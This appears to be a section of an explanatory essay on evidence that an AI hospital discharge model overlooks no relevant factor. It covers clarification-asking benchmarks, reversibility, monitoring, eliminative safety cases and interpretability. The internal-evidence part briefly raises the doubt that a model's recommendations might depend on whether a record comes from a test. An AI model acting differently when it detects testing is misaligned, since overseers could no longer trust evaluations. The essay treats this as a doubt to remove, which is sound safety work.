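In the spring of 2026, models did badly when facts were missing. Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, the figures were 69% and 9%. Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, compared with 38 for Opus 4.6. These scores are comparable with each other but not with the spring results, because those put Opus 4.6 at 24% for both types of task together.

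These results show that models can learn to ask, but the benchmark makes it fairly easy to know that asking is worthwhile. The instructions tell the agent to consult a knowledgeable colleague about anything it can't resolve. Every task also contains gaps, so there are none on which a good agent should ask nothing.

Agents asked questions much less often when *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran some of the tasks in the software that developers normally use. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of these tasks with its default settings and 53% after the researchers added forceful instructions to ask. Similar efforts raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. The hospital should therefore test whether its model asks questions in the exact software that the wards will use.

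Some older models rarely asked clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested each of three models on 100 office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average already about halfway through the work.

A model may also recognise that a question is unclear and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. When asked the questions directly, they nearly always answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The gap is probably smaller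 than these figures suggest, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. A hospital that gives its model longer records should check whether they have the same effect.

Evidence from real use is more encouraging but less precise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

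A model can sometimes look up what it needs instead of asking a person. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first guesses what the user really wants to know. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free to talk. This step helped modestly, and only when the agent had a tool that could retrieve the missing fact. The discharge model could check the lift itself if the hospital gave it access to the landlord's repair log, but someone would have to think of arranging that.

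The hospital can partly avoid this problem by having the model ask every patient or relative an open question, such as whether anything at home would make the next few days difficult. Nobody has to think of lifts to write that question, and the man's daughter may well mention the lift when asked. The hospital could then claim that the model always gives someone who knows the home a chance to object. That claim depends on this person knowing what is wrong and realising that it matters, and on the model acting on the answer.

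### Keeping actions reversible

A missed factor does less damage if someone can undo the decision. The hospital could hold the man's bed until evening and tell the ambulance crew to bring him back if they can't get him into his flat. It could then claim that a wrong discharge means a wasted journey for most patients, even though nobody listed broken lifts as a factor.

This works only if someone notices the problem in time. The crew will notice a broken lift, but not that his wife, who was going to cook for him, went into hospital that morning. Some harm, such as a fall on the stairs, also happens too quickly to undo.

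Most actions AI agents take today seem reversible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million individual actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But Anthropic looked at each action separately and couldn't see their combined effects. Cancelling a prescription, releasing a bed and booking an ambulance may each be easy to reverse at noon, but reversing all three at midnight may be much harder.

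Even a cautious default can go wrong. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, and stopping when unsure can block an emergency crew. Keeping a patient in hospital can also do harm, since he may catch an infection or take a bed that someone else needs. The hospital therefore has to decide which default is safer for which patients, and that decision also depends on context.

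### Monitoring after release

Testing can continue after the hospital starts using the model. If a broken lift is the deciding factor in one discharge in 10,000, a surgical department with 11,000 discharges a year will see such a case about once a year. Fifty similar departments using the same model would see about one a week. Even if staff reported only a quarter of the misses, a shared register would receive about one report a month, and somebody would probably notice the pattern within the first year.

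Like a random sample, the register can reveal factors that nobody listed. Koopman and colleagues suggest that developers record near misses as well as accidents, so that they can respond before a similar case does serious harm. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track indicators of safety in use and feed problems back to the engineers. Koopman and Widen contrast it with an older standard that also allows for later improvements but is based on the presumption that developers can make a vehicle acceptably safe before release.

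The hospitals could claim that recurring misses will come to light and lead to repairs. That depends on people reporting them, and sometimes nobody connects the harm with the discharge. Later repairs also don't protect the first patients affected. If a carers' strike affects all fifty departments in the same week, many patients could be stranded before anyone finishes a repair. Koopman and colleagues warn that any argument based on fixing problems quickly has to deal with such simultaneous failures.

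Repairs may fail too, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests. Koopman suspects the cause is training a single network to handle everything from camera images to steering, which makes it hard for engineers to tell which new examples will remove an unwanted behavior. Even a successful repair changes the model, so the hospital has to re-establish its earlier claims about the rate and the list.

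### Removing doubts one by one

Engineers often combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide an overall claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. In an *eliminative* argument, they list the reasons for doubting each claim and try to remove them one at a time. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as "absence of doubt", which increases as doubts are eliminated.

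Suppose the hospital claims that its model responds properly to broken lifts because it passed 59 pairs of test records. A nurse might object that the model sent someone home to a broken lift last week, which would make the claim false. Someone else might object that the test records were tidier than real ones, which casts doubt on the evidence. A third person might object that the model passed only because it reacted to the word "broken", and would miss a note that the engineer is coming on Thursday. In that case, the conclusion does not follow even if the evidence is sound. Each objection needs a different response, and testing another 59 pairs of the same type would not answer any of them.

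In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use this principle to justify confidence in such arguments. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the underlying idea in the 1970s and called this kind of support Baconian, after Francis Bacon, who thought science should advance by ruling out rival explanations. One of Cohen's examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees see colour. Bees that had found sugar water on a blue card kept returning to blue cards. Von Frisch moved the card in case they were remembering its position, surrounded it with many shades of grey in case they were judging brightness, and covered it with glass in case they were following a smell. Each variation removed a doubt that would have remained even if he had repeated the first experiment a thousand times.

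Cohen's idea explains why a varied test can be more useful than a large one. Another 3,000 ordinary patients would lower the bound on the model's miss rate, but they would hardly affect the doubt about lifts if none of them had a broken lift. His scale differs from ordinary probability, so turning it into a percentage is risky. A hospital that has removed eight doubts out of ten isn't 80% sure, because it could reach 47 out of 49 just by dividing one of the removed doubts into forty smaller ones.

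Ordinary probabilities are also hard to use here, because when a conclusion depends on many components, each component needs a higher probability than the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident in its conclusion requires being 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With forty such components, each would need about 99.9%. Several independent arguments for the same claim could make this easier, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can often justify such high figures. They still found that trying to estimate the probabilities could improve the argument.

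An eliminative argument cannot remove a doubt that nobody has raised. Once the hospital has answered every doubt on its list, it can claim that none of those doubts remains, but the list is open-ended for the same reason as the list of relevant factors. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws, since developers miss some flaws in their own systems. Outsiders will add doubts, but they can't show that the list is complete. An honest safety case for the discharge model would therefore include the doubt that everyone has missed some relevant factor. The hospital can limit the damage from such factors through random sampling, open questions and monitoring, but it can't remove that doubt.

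### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can remove some doubts by examining a model's internal activity. They might give the model many pairs of records that differ only in whether the lift works, and look for a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two versions. If they find one, they can replace the "broken" pattern with the "working" pattern and see whether the recommendation changes. If it never changes, the model represents the lift but probably doesn't use that representation to decide. They would still have to check for a second representation, since a network can hold the same information in more than one place.

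This could tell the hospital more than a failed paired test, which shows only that the recommendation stayed the same. If the model doesn't represent the lift, its developers may need to train it on more notes about lifts, but if it represents the lift and ignores it, they need to change how it decides. Researchers could also look for a representation of something that should make no difference, such as whether a record comes from a test. Showing that this representation doesn't affect the recommendations would remove a doubt that testers can't easily remove by varying the cases.

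Internal evidence is much weaker support for the claim that the model overlooks nothing, because a search for specific factors covers only those that researchers have thought of. Some methods sort a model's activity into patterns without researchers specifying what to look for, and people then try to interpret the results. These methods might reveal an unexpected factor that the model uses, but they can't reveal one that it doesn't represent, because the patterns come from the model. Even a complete list of what the model represents would have to be compared with a list of everything that could matter to a patient, which nobody has.

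### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | For the discharge model | Depends on | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | Misses a factor in under 0.1% of discharges from three wards | Random cases, alert graders, no change in model or patients | Which patients it fails |
| List claim | Responds properly to listed circumstances in stated combinations | Realistic records, with one factor varied at a time | Unlisted factors |
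| Comparative claim | Misses factors less often than five named nurses | An independent standard, and nurses working as usual | Who is harmed, and what both miss |
| Conformal deferral | Lists the nurses' decision for at least 80% of patients | New patients like the calibration patients | Confident mistakes |
| Asking | Gives someone who knows the home a chance to object | That person knowing what matters | Problems nobody mentions |
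| Reversible actions | Limits most wrong discharges to a wasted journey | Someone noticing in time | Harm that comes quickly or unnoticed |
| Monitoring | Recurring misses lead to repairs | Reports, and repairs that work | The first patients affected |
| Eliminative argument | No listed doubt remains | Sound evidence and outside critics | Unlisted doubts |
| Internal evidence | A factor the model represents has no effect on its decisions | Finding every representation of that factor | Factors the model doesn't represent |
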